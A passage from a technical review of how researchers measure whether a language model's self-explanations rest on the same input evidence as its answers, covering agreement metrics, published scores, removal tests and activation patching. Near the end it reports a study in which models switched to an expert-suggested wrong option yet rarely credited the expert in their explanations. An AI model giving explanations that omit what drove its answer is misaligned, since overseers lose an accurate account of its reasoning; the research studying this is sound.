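Whether we keep the signs or take absolute values can reverse the result. If the postcode's contribution were −0.50 in the explanation and the other four contributions matched the answer's, the cosine would be −0.54 and Spearman would be 0. With absolute values, both would be 1. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement between two attributions, and 19 named a mismatch in sign. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one attribution and against the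 same denial in another. To capture such cases, Krishna and colleagues define *sign agreement*, a version of top-k overlap that counts a shared input only if its sign is the same in both lists.

Comparing attributions by absolute value can hide large disagreements in sign. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared its attributions before and after. For integrated gradients, the Spearman correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

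Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of that work, trace part of the high score to zeros that the two lists share. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from their handwritten-digit dataset are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero. They show that two lists of random positive numbers have a Spearman correlation above 0.8 when the same half of the entries is zero in both, because those entries rank at the bottom of both lists. When they counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation on absolute values leveled off at about 0.4. Text has the same problem if a researcher holds some tokens fixed, gives them zeros in both lists, and uses absolute values or a method whose scores are never negative. This is another reason to leave fixed tokens out of the comparison.

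Keeping the signs is the better default, but it can penalize an accurate explanation. Suppose a good income made "reject" less probable, and the explanation reads "despite a good income, the debts are too high". Income contributes negatively to the answer but probably positively to the explanation, because the model would be less likely to write those words if the income were hidden. A signed measure counts this as disagreement, although the explanation describes the role of income correctly. A low signed score with a high absolute score is therefore a reason to check the explanation for words like "despite" and "although".

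### All the tokens or only the most important

An explanation usually gives only a few reasons, while a question may have 80 tokens, most of which matter little to either output. But Spearman correlation counts a swap between the 60th and 61st tokens as much as a swap between the first and second. If the five most important tokens of an 80-token question matched exactly and the other 75 were in random order, the correlation would average only about 0.18.

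Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, make this objection to rank correlation with an invented example. Two attribution methods explain why a classifier labels "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other gives it 0.80. Both score the remaining six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Pearson correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, is −0.43. Spearman would be −0.25. Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson is the better measure because both methods clearly pick out "great".

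They also report that Pearson was consistently higher than Kendall's tau on two small text classifiers. This is weaker evidence because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.33. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found mostly low agreement between attribution methods using Kendall's tau, and similar results with Spearman and Pearson. So changing the measure doesn't always raise a low score.

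Top-k overlap ignores the tail but requires a choice of *k*. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a low *k* can leave out important tokens, while a high *k* brings in unimportant ones and inflates agreement. When *k* equals the number of tokens, the overlap is always 1. A fixed *k* therefore inflates agreement more on short questions than on long ones.

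One solution is to choose *k* separately for each list, based on its scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, count a token as important if its score is above the list's average and higher than the scores of both neighboring tokens. They tested this on a small classifier with sentence pairs from *e-SNLI* that averaged 21 tokens. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens with one attribution method and 7.3 with another, while people had highlighted about 4. Comparing neighbors suits running text, where several words in a phrase may share one signal, but wouldn't make sense for the fields of a loan form. The rule also doesn't account for negative scores, and the answer and explanation may get different values of *k*.

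Kamp and colleagues also propose a score that handles unequal sets. Each token gets the share of lists that include it among their important tokens, and the score is the average over all tokens that at least one list includes. For the loan example with *k* = 3, debts and age get 1, while postcode and income get 0.5, so the score is 0.75. With two lists, this score can't fall below 0.5, even when the lists share no important tokens, so comparing it directly with an ordinary overlap score would be misleading.

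Sometimes only one or two inputs matter. Of the 25 data scientists, 16 told Krishna and colleagues that they check the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary outranks credit score. A bank's auditor might need to know whether the postcode outranks income in both lists. In the loan example, the postcode outranks income for the answer but not for the explanation that ranks income first, a difference that any average over all five inputs would show less clearly.

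A general score should focus on the most important tokens, because small attributions are mostly estimation error. Signed cosine similarity and Pearson correlation give large attributions more weight without a cutoff. However, a single very large attribution can dominate either measure, so it helps to also check top-*k* overlap at two or three values of *k*.

### The case for Spearman over cosine

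Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman to cosine because it separates explanations of the same answer more widely. For each question, they recorded the lowest and highest scores among five explanations. On the commonsense questions in ECQA, with LIME attributions from the larger of their two small 2024 Llama models, the average lowest and highest scores were 0.077 and 0.087 for cosine, and 0.05 and 0.32 for Spearman. They needed to pick the best explanation to build training data, and a measure that gives all five nearly the same score is of little help with that.

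They say cosine's narrow range comes from its sensitivity to "attribution scale". Cosine doesn't depend on the overall scale of a list, so "scale" can only mean the relative sizes within it. A few tokens with very large contributions to all five explanations would produce the narrow range, because cosine would then depend almost entirely on those tokens. If they were part of the prompt's fixed wording, cosine would fail to reflect real differences elsewhere. If they were the words that mattered most to all five explanations, the explanations would really be similar and cosine would measure that correctly.

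Admoni and colleagues also report that Spearman scores are consistently higher than cosine scores, and infer that models preserve the ranking of words better than the sizes of their contributions. But for the larger model with LIME, average cosine was higher than average Spearman on both sets of science questions (0.14 against 0.12, and 0.16 against 0.11). Cosine and Spearman are also on different scales, so one being higher doesn't mean a model preserves that property better.

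Random error also spreads scores out, so a wider spread alone does not make Spearman the better measure. If five random rankings of an 80-token question were each compared with the same answer ranking, the highest and lowest Spearman scores would differ by about 0.26 on average. The gap on ECQA was 0.27. The average score there was 0.18, so the rankings were not entirely random, but much of the difference between the best and worst explanations could still be due to chance. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, unless two attributions tend to rank inputs in opposite orders, expected Spearman is lowest when their ranks are unrelated, as with pure noise. The explanation with the lowest score may therefore just have the noisiest attribution.

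Parcalabescu and Frank see stability as an advantage. They ran CC-SHAP three times on 100 examples with seven models and found little variation, which they attribute to input contributions staying almost the same even when the explanation's wording changed. Admoni and colleagues treat similar stability in cosine as a weakness. Repeating the attribution for a single explanation with new random samples would help show which view is right. If that explanation's Spearman score changes by 0.2 or more between repeats, a gap of that size between two explanations is weak evidence of a real difference.

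Comparing ranks makes the most sense when the two lists come from different attribution methods. In Krishna and colleagues' interviews, 24 of the 25 data scientists said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's are the coefficients of a fitted formula and Shapley values add up to a prediction. When one method produces both lists, the relative sizes of the values are also informative, and Spearman correlation loses that information.

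Once the attributions exist, computing several measures of agreement takes very little extra work. *XU-RS* (2026), which uses attributions to explain uncertainty in language models, uses three measures to check whether repeated calculations agree. It adds up absolute attributions within the question and within each answer option, then requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings of these sections. It also requires an average overlap of at least 0.75 among the top 20 tokens, and a median difference of at most 0.02 between the sections' shares of the total. These thresholds are for two calculations of the same attribution, so they are too strict for comparing an answer with an explanation. But in the loan example, measuring rank, overlap and share together would have revealed both the change of main reason in one explanation and the postcode's smaller share in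 the other.

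## What scores language models get

Most published scores for language models come from two collections. Parcalabescu and Frank's covers eleven open models with 100 questions per task, and PSCB covers two open models with about 21,000 questions. In both, agreement between answer and explanation is mostly positive but low. A 2026 study reports much higher scores, but differences in its setup may account for the gap. All the models in the three studies date from 2024 or earlier.

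### Eleven open models on five tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank tested five pairs of models and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat version of it, tuned further to follow instructions. The tasks were *e-SNLI*, ComVE (choosing which of two sentences goes against common sense), and three from the BIG-Bench Hard collection: judging causes, working out what a pronoun refers to, and putting five objects in order from clues. Each model wrote post-hoc explanations in one run and chains of thought in another.

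The table gives CC-SHAP scores for *e-SNLI* and the average over all five tasks.

| Model | e-SNLI, post-hoc | e-SNLI, chain of thought | Five tasks, post-hoc | Five tasks, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
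| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The scores are low, given a maximum of 1. The highest across all tasks and both kinds of explanation is 0.35, for GPT-2 with a chain of thought on ComVE, where its accuracy was 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest is −0.37, for Mistral 7B with a chain of thought on the ordering task. A negative score means words that made the answer more probable tended to make the explanation less probable.

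On post-hoc explanations, chat versions scored higher than their base versions in 22 of 25 comparisons. Parcalabescu and Frank describe Falcon as the exception, but on post-hoc explanations only Falcon 40B had lower chat scores, on three of the five tasks. With chains of thought, the chat version of Falcon 7B scored lower than its base version on four of the five tasks. The Falcon base models also had less room to improve, since their scores were mostly above zero.

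One ComVE question asks whether "Lobsters live in the ocean" or "Lobsters live in the mountains" is against common sense. The base version of LLaMA 2 13B picked the ocean sentence, then explained that it is against common sense for lobsters to live in the mountains. The chat version picked the mountains sentence and explained that lobsters are marine animals. A base model has had little training in answering questions about its own last reply, so its explanation may just be a likely sentence about lobsters. However, only the chat versions' prompts had markers around the user's turns, so the prompt format may account for some of the difference.

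On *e-SNLI*, a model's scores for post-hoc explanations and chains of thought differ by 0.04 on average, which fits Parcalabescu and Frank's description of them as very close. On the pronoun task they differ by 0.15, and Falcon 40B goes from 0.20 to −0.21. Averaged over the five chat models and all the tasks, post-hoc explanations scored 0.13 and chains of thought 0.05, so writing the reasoning first did not bring the evidence behind the answer and the explanation closer together in these models.

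The low scores should be read with some caution because many of the models could barely do the tasks. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, nine of the eleven models were between 21% and 41% accurate when answering directly. If a model chooses its label by habit or by the position of the options, its answer depends on little that a sensible explanation could also depend on. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a high score. Three of the chat models got more than 90% of the ComVE questions right, and their post-hoc scores there were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.11.

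The researchers also tested how a small change to a question affects the attributions. They inserted the word "outside" into a question about reading and recomputed the contributions for five models. In four of them, the contributions to the answer hardly changed, while the contributions to the explanation changed a lot. In GPT-2, neither changed much. This is only one question, but the result suggests that explanations are sensitive to details of wording that have little effect on answers.

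### Five explanations per answer in PSCB

PSCB is much larger, with roughly 85,800 answers and five times as many explanations, but these cover only 21,445 multiple-choice questions. Two models each answered every question twice, using a different software version for each attribution method. Half of the questions come from the ECQA dataset. The rest come from three others: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain science questions, and CODAH, which contains commonsense questions that people wrote to be hard for models.

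For each answer, Admoni and colleagues report the lowest, average and highest agreement among its five explanations. The table shows their Spearman correlations in that order. LIG stands for layer integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, LIME | Llama 3.1 8B, LIG | Llama 3.2 3B, LIME | Llama 3.2 3B, LIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.05, 0.18, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.49 | 0.10, 0.22, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.39, 0.47 |
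| ARC-Easy | −0.01, 0.12, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.46, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.02, 0.11, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.52 | 0.06, 0.18, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.41, 0.49 |
| CODAH | 0.07, 0.20, 0.33 | not reported | 0.07, 0.19, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.54 |

The attribution method affects scores more than the model or the dataset does. Average scores range from 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and from 0.39 to 0.46 with layer integrated gradients. Random error in LIME could produce a gap this large. If two LIME runs on the same output correlated at only about 0.43, a true agreement of 0.42 would be measured as roughly 0.18.

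The higher scores are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The same attribution lists that gave Llama 3.1 8B a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on ECQA had an average cosine similarity of only 0.017. Since cosine similarity depends mostly on the few largest attributions, the most likely interpretation is that the answer and the explanation rank the many minor tokens similarly but differ on the few major ones, which matter most for judging whether they rest on the same evidence.

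With LIME, the Spearman and cosine scores are closer together, and Spearman is not always higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average Spearman score is no higher than the average cosine score on either ARC dataset. Among the lowest-scoring explanations, cosine is higher in six of the eight model-dataset combinations.

The two attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients, also disagree about which explanation is most consistent. Admoni and colleagues used each method to rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. The methods chose the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would average the same 20% and 60%, although the researchers describe the agreement between the methods as moderate.

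Correct answers do not have more consistent explanations than wrong ones. Admoni and colleagues split the LIME scores by whether the answer was right, for both models on all four datasets. The average Spearman correlation was higher for correct answers in three of the eight cases, higher for wrong answers in three, and equal in two. The largest difference was 0.011. The differences in cosine were at most 0.010, again in both directions. This makes sense because a model can choose a wrong option because of some word and then write an explanation that depends on the same word. A user therefore can't treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

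The researchers also ran Qwen2.5 7B, another open model from 2024, on ECQA to see whether the results were specific to Llama. Its Spearman correlations were 0.11 for the lowest-scoring explanations and 0.37 for the highest, close to what the two Llama models got with LIME.

### The question about sails

For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered one ECQA question with "windy". Of the five explanations for that answer, the most consistent, that wind fills sails, scored 0.25, and the least consistent, about calm seas, scored 0.08.

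Both scores are below this model's averages on ECQA, which are 0.35 for the best of five and 0.10 for the worst. An explanation that a reader would probably accept as matching the answer has a Spearman correlation of only 0.25, because the correlation also covers the many other words in the question and the options, where the two lists have little in common.

The low-scoring explanation may not be flawed. A person might well justify "windy" by contrast, saying that a boat gets nowhere on calm seas, and that explanation would have to depend on other words. Part of the agreement on "windy" may also come from copying, since the answer and the explanation probably both repeat that word from the list of options.

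Another ECQA example is easier to judge because the explanation with the lowest consistency score is also factually wrong. Llama 3.2 3B chose "Mexico", and the words "Colorado", "two", "states" and "Mexico" contributed most to that answer. The explanation wrongly mentioned a border with Chihuahua, which has no support in the answer attribution.

### Much higher scores in a later study

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) computed CC-SHAP for six open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They were studying *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, but also reported scores for the unmodified models. The explanations were chains of thought elicited with "Let's think step by step". One of their datasets, HealthFC, contains questions about whether medical claims are true.

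| Model | e-SNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

On *e-SNLI*, no model in Parcalabescu and Frank's study scored above 0.18 with a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues, whose lowest score is 0.74, do not explain the difference. Their newer models are unlikely to explain it, given the results in PSCB. Llama 3 8B has a CC-SHAP score, which is a cosine similarity, of 0.95 on ECQA. In PSCB, its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, has an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 on the same dataset. The CC-SHAP setup uses Shapley values instead of LIME, a chain of thought instead of a post-hoc explanation, a different prompt, and a different way of combining the explanation's tokens.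 Fixed prompt wording could also have raised the scores if it was included in the comparison.

A model can score high even when it does the task badly. Llama 3 8B scored 0.74 although it labeled only 35% of the *e-SNLI* pairs correctly, about the rate of guessing.

Quantization lowered CC-SHAP by about 0.05 on average, but its effect was large in some cases. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3 70B's score on *e-SNLI* fell from 0.74 to 0.28, while its accuracy rose from 60% to 62%. A different 4-bit method raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 0.82 to 0.90. Researchers often quantize large models because attribution takes so much memory, but these results suggest that a quantized model's scores may not carry over to the original model.

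For now, a score is informative only when compared with other scores from the same setup. A CC-SHAP score of 0.5 would be far above any in Parcalabescu and Frank's tables but well below most that Wang and colleagues report.

### The effect of model size

Parcalabescu and Frank found no relation between model size and agreement, but said they could not rule one out. Only LLaMA 2 and Falcon came in two sizes, so their data could hardly have settled the question. The five-task post-hoc average was higher for the larger LLaMA 2 chat model than for the smaller one, and about the same for the two base models. The larger Falcon did better than the smaller one in the base version and slightly worse in the chat version.

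In PSCB, whether the 3B or the 8B model scores higher depends on the attribution method. With LIME, the 3B model has a higher average Spearman correlation on three of the four datasets. With layer integrated gradients, the 8B model scores higher on all three datasets that have scores for both models.

The Qwen2.5 results from Wang and colleagues are the strongest sign that CC-SHAP scores rise with model size. On ECQA, the score rises from 0.04 at 7 billion parameters to 0.80 at 72 billion, and on HealthFC it rises slightly with each increase in size. But Llama 3 70B scored no higher than Llama 3 8B on any dataset, and much lower on HealthFC. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. They base this partly on a separate test, and their CC-SHAP scores support it for Qwen2.5 but not for Llama 3.

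Scores rise more clearly with model size in studies that use other tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and found a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), larger models were better at mentioning the factors that influenced an answer without also mentioning irrelevant ones. Larger models may score higher on these tests because they are better at predicting their own behavior or choosing what to mention, skills that don't directly raise attribution agreement.

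In the same 2025 study, explanations from instruction-tuned models did best on ECQA, but those from base models did best on e-SNLI. This complicates the finding about chat tuning, because four of Parcalabescu and Frank's five chat models had scored above their base versions on e-SNLI. PSCB and Wang et al. tested only instruction-tuned models, so the claim that tuning increases attribution agreement still rests on five pairs of models from 2023.

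### Reasoning models, other languages and closed models

No published study compares answer and explanation attributions for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In the nearest work, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning of four such models into steps and estimates how much each step's log-probability depends on each earlier step. The first and last steps had special influence, and there were signs that the models return to the question in the middle and later stages. These results give some information about how the question enters the reasoning, but they don't show whether a later explanation draws on the same parts of the question.

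The usual comparison would need some adapting for models that reason before answering. When Qwen3 8B did so, about 80% of its answer's attribution went to the reasoning text, so a comparison over the question's words alone would cover at most about a fifth of what the answer depended on. The comparison can also be slow to compute. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) left CC-SHAP out of its experiments on larger models for that reason. Faster tools such as DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues built for reasoning models, now make the computation manageable for small open models.

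The published scores are also for English. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for other languages in *Lost in Interpretation*. They machine-translated three English datasets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and had two open models from 2024 give a label, copy out the words they cited as evidence, and write an explanation in either the language of the question or English. They then masked the cited words to see whether the label changed. For Qwen2.5 7B on the Hindi version of *e-SNLI*, the label changed 72% of the time when the explanation was in Hindi and 46% when it was in English, although accuracy was about the same. Asking for an English explanation led the model to cite words that mattered less to its answer. The study did not measure which input words influenced the explanation, so agreement scores might not show the same drop.

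The leading closed models have no published scores of this kind. Parcalabescu and Frank chose open models because their method needs token probabilities, which closed models often do not expose, and because it runs the model many times, which gets expensive when a company charges for each request.

Researchers test closed models by asking them about their own answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models explained their decisions once using whole fields and once using single words, and the study checked whether the two explanations were consistent. These two models had the highest correlations of those tested, but the correlations were still modest. Because the check only compares one self-explanation with another, both could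 match perfectly and still leave out whatever drove the decision.

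## Checking agreement by removing or patching inputs

An agreement score compares two lists of estimates, so it is only as accurate as those estimates. An *intervention* tests more directly whether the answer and the explanation rest on the same evidence. The researcher changes the words that mattered most for the answer and measures the effect on the explanation, then does the reverse. If they do rest on the same evidence, and "sails" had a large effect on the answer "windy", changing "sails" should damage the explanation too.

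LIME and Shapley values also hide words, but each uses the results to build a list for a single output. This test uses the list for one output to choose which words to change, then measures the damage to the other output. Changing almost any word does some damage, so the test needs a baseline, usually the damage from changing an equal number of randomly chosen words.

### Adding noise to the question

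Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on T5-Base, a small text-to-text model. They trained three copies, one on *e-SNLI* and one on each of two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations by crowd workers. Questions have three options in the older version and five in the newer one. Each copy learned to write a label followed by an explanation.

Both tests need a number for how good an explanation is. The researchers trained two more models to choose the correct label, one from the question alone and one from the question plus an explanation, and took the difference:

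explanation quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

On the older CoS-E, accuracy from the question alone was 69.16%. Human-written explanations raised it by 21.26 points, while T5's own explanations lowered it by 6.21 points. One reason is that T5 chose the right option only 64.84% of the time. When it chose a wrong option, its explanation usually supported that option and could mislead the model given that explanation.

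For the noise test, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and gradually raised its variance from 0 to 35. If the noise ruined only the label or only the explanation, the two could not be closely connected inside the model. On the older version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality reached its lowest point at 20. The other datasets gave similar results, so the models passed the test.

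One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a reasonable explanation. At 20, it didn't produce a proper label and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it repeated "indigestion", one of the other options, over and over.

In this example, the model could barely write English by the time the noise variance reached 20. The label and the explanation come from the same network reading the same noisy input, so a general breakdown would ruin both even if they depended on different words. The noise also affects every word, so the test can't show which ones matter.

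### Removing words and retraining

The other test targets particular words, using a procedure called *remove and retrain*:

1. Rank the tokens of each question by importance for the label, using gradients, and rank them again by importance for the explanation.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every training and test question.
3. Train a new model on the masked training questions and score it on the masked test questions.
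4. Compare it with a model trained and tested with the same share of random tokens masked.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first tested each token ranking on its own output. Masking the label's top tokens lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the explanation's top tokens likewise lowered explanation quality more. They then tested each ranking on the other output. Masking the explanation's top tokens lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the label's own top tokens. Masking the label's top tokens also lowered explanation quality more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

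Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed the procedure for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. A classifier trained on normal images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but one retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Retraining thus separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images, which caused most of the drop to 0.5%.

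### Reasons to doubt the result

Wiegreffe and colleagues counted a model as passing if damage in at least one direction was "notably different from random". They reported damage in both directions, so requiring both would not have changed the result. But they set no threshold for "notably". Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the models passed, and suggested that loose thresholds and untested design choices might explain it. The complaint about design choices is only partly fair, because Wiegreffe and colleagues did compare several ways of computing the gradient rankings.

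The explanation quality score makes the test even looser. Once an explanation is bad enough, it no longer affects the output of the model reading it, and the score rises back toward zero. The researchers therefore counted a lower score than random masking as damage before this turning point, and a higher score as damage after it. The turning point is hard to locate with only three levels of masking.

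The explanation's score also depends on the label. T5 writes its label first, so if masking leads it to a wrong label, it will probably justify that label, and the explanation will score badly. The score may therefore drop even if the explanation does not use the masked words. Masking the explanation's top tokens and measuring label accuracy avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence.

Random masking is also a weak baseline. Many tokens in a question are words like "the" and "of", so almost any method that picks out nouns and verbs will do more damage than random masking. In the paper's appendix, two versions of the gradient ranking, with and without multiplying by the input, did about equally well on the older CoS-E. Yet their top 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens overlapped by only 17%, 24% and 31%, while random choices would overlap by 10%, 20% and 30%. If masking either of two nearly unrelated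 sets of tokens can damage the label, damage across outputs doesn't show that the label and the explanation share their most important words.

In the attributions for the hamburger question, the label depended heavily on the option "have fun", while the explanation drew more evenly on the whole question, with peaks at words such as "trying". The model still passed a test that averages over a dataset.

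The most serious problem is that the retrained model is not the one that produced the rankings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely used the removed inputs. *GANMEX* (2020), which compares ways of explaining image classifiers, instead describes the procedure as a measure of how well a ranking finds the key features of the dataset.

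Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an accurate attribution can score worse on this test than one that contains no information about the model. Suppose every input consists of two random bits and the correct label always equals the first. If a model depends on the second bit, an accurate attribution method will select that bit. Removing it leaves the label readable from the first, so the retrained model does well and the accurate attribution gets a poor score. A rule that selects the first bit for every model gets a perfect score. In their experiments on images, blurring the attributions improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

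Because the explanations in *e-SNLI* justify the labels, the words that determine the label are often the words the explanation needs. A new model trained without them will do worse at both tasks, regardless of which words the original model used. The removal result is therefore good evidence that the same words in the data are useful for both tasks, but much weaker evidence that T5 used the same words for both outputs.

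Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If a question contains both "sails" and "boat", a model retrained without "sails" may compensate by using "boat", even if the original model depended only on "sails".

### Patching activations

*Activation patching* keeps the original model and intervenes on its internal state. For each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers at every layer, called a *hidden state*, which later layers and later tokens read. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use patching to find which hidden states matter for the answer and which matter for a post-hoc explanation. Their method needs three kinds of run:

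1. In the *clean run*, give the model the original question, save all its hidden states, and record the probability of the output.
2. In the *corrupted run*, replace some words so that the correct answer changes, and record the probability of the original output again.
3. In the *patched run*, repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the hidden state of one token at one layer with the saved clean state. Record how much of the probability comes back.

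The effect of the hidden state for token *i* at layer *l* is:

*C*(*i*, *l*) = *p*(output in the patched run) − *p*(output in the corrupted run)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and patching one hidden state raises it to 0.50. The patch's effect is 0.40, half of the 0.80 that the corruption removed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports this fraction, calculated from logits instead of probabilities.

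Repeating the patched run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Yeo and colleagues compute one grid for the answer and another for the explanation, averaging the effects over the explanation's tokens. They compare the two grids using cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does. The resulting score, *Causal Faithfulness*, depends on both which words supply the evidence and where in the network that evidence has its effect.

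The results depend on how the input is corrupted. An older approach adds noise to the embeddings of the chosen words. In a test with the 2B chat version of Gemma 2, noise made the model about equally likely to give either of two answers, which suggests it could no longer do the task. Replacing the words swapped the two probabilities, as a real change in the question should.

Another experiment on the same model compared patching with Shapley values, using pairs of statements that differ in a few words. In nearly 95% of cases, patching gave those words higher average scores than the rest in both statements. Shapley values did so in only 50% of cases. The comparison favors patching because patching corrupts the input by changing exactly those words, so restoring their early hidden states almost restores the original question.

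### Results on Gemma 2

Yeo and colleagues tested six open models from 2024, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes. They used 100 questions from each of CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE. The table gives the Causal Faithfulness scores.

| Model size | CoS-E, base | CoS-E, chat | e-SNLI, base | e-SNLI, chat | ComVE, base | ComVE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
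| 9B | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons, which fits Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that chat versions usually have higher CC-SHAP scores for post-hoc explanations. However, the prompts for the base models included three worked examples, while those for the chat models included none. The base models' scores rose with each increase in model size. The chat models' scores mostly rose from 2B to 9B, then changed little on two of the three tasks.

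CC-SHAP scores for the same models ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, and the 27B chat model scored below its base version on all three tasks. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about chat tuning at that size.

Agreement rose in 17 of 18 cases and stayed the same in the other when the researchers averaged over layers to get one number per token, but it fell in 17 of 18 when they averaged over tokens to get one per layer. Agreement was therefore higher on which words mattered than on which layers they mattered in. Comparing only words, as in PSCB, could miss this difference.

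In one *e-SNLI* example, the researchers changed a color word in the premise, and the hypothesis mentioned "red curtains". For the 9B models, that phrase mattered for the answer in both versions. It also mattered for the chat model's explanation, but the base model's explanation grid did not highlight it.

Patching has its own limits. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so hidden states before the first changed word are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching them has no effect. The grid therefore leaves out the start of the question. The replacement words must also split into the same number of tokens as the originals so that every position lines up.

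### Controls for patching

Similar grids don't prove that the model used the same information for both outputs. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object that such methods find which parts of a network contributed but don't examine what those parts represent. They look instead for the explanation's content inside the model. For example, to name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify him as Ingmar Bergman. If the explanation mentions Bergman, they check whether his name can be read from the hidden states computed while the model answers.

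In Gemma 2 27B, the name in the explanation was readable for 68.8% of correct answers and 60.2% of wrong ones. Even when the name is readable, the model may not have used it to reach the answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests that gap between what is readable and what a model uses. It adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This made three small open models from 2024 and 2025 choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations credited the expert at most 6.4% of the time. The omission alone doesn't show whether the explanation depended on the expert's opinion, because the opinion could affect an explanation that doesn't mention it.

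Eftekharizadeh patched hidden states from the answer run into the explanation run, which shifted the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Hidden states from a control run, with the same model answer but a different option attributed to the expert, shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting hidden states from another run, regardless of the expert's supposed choice, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence of shared computation.

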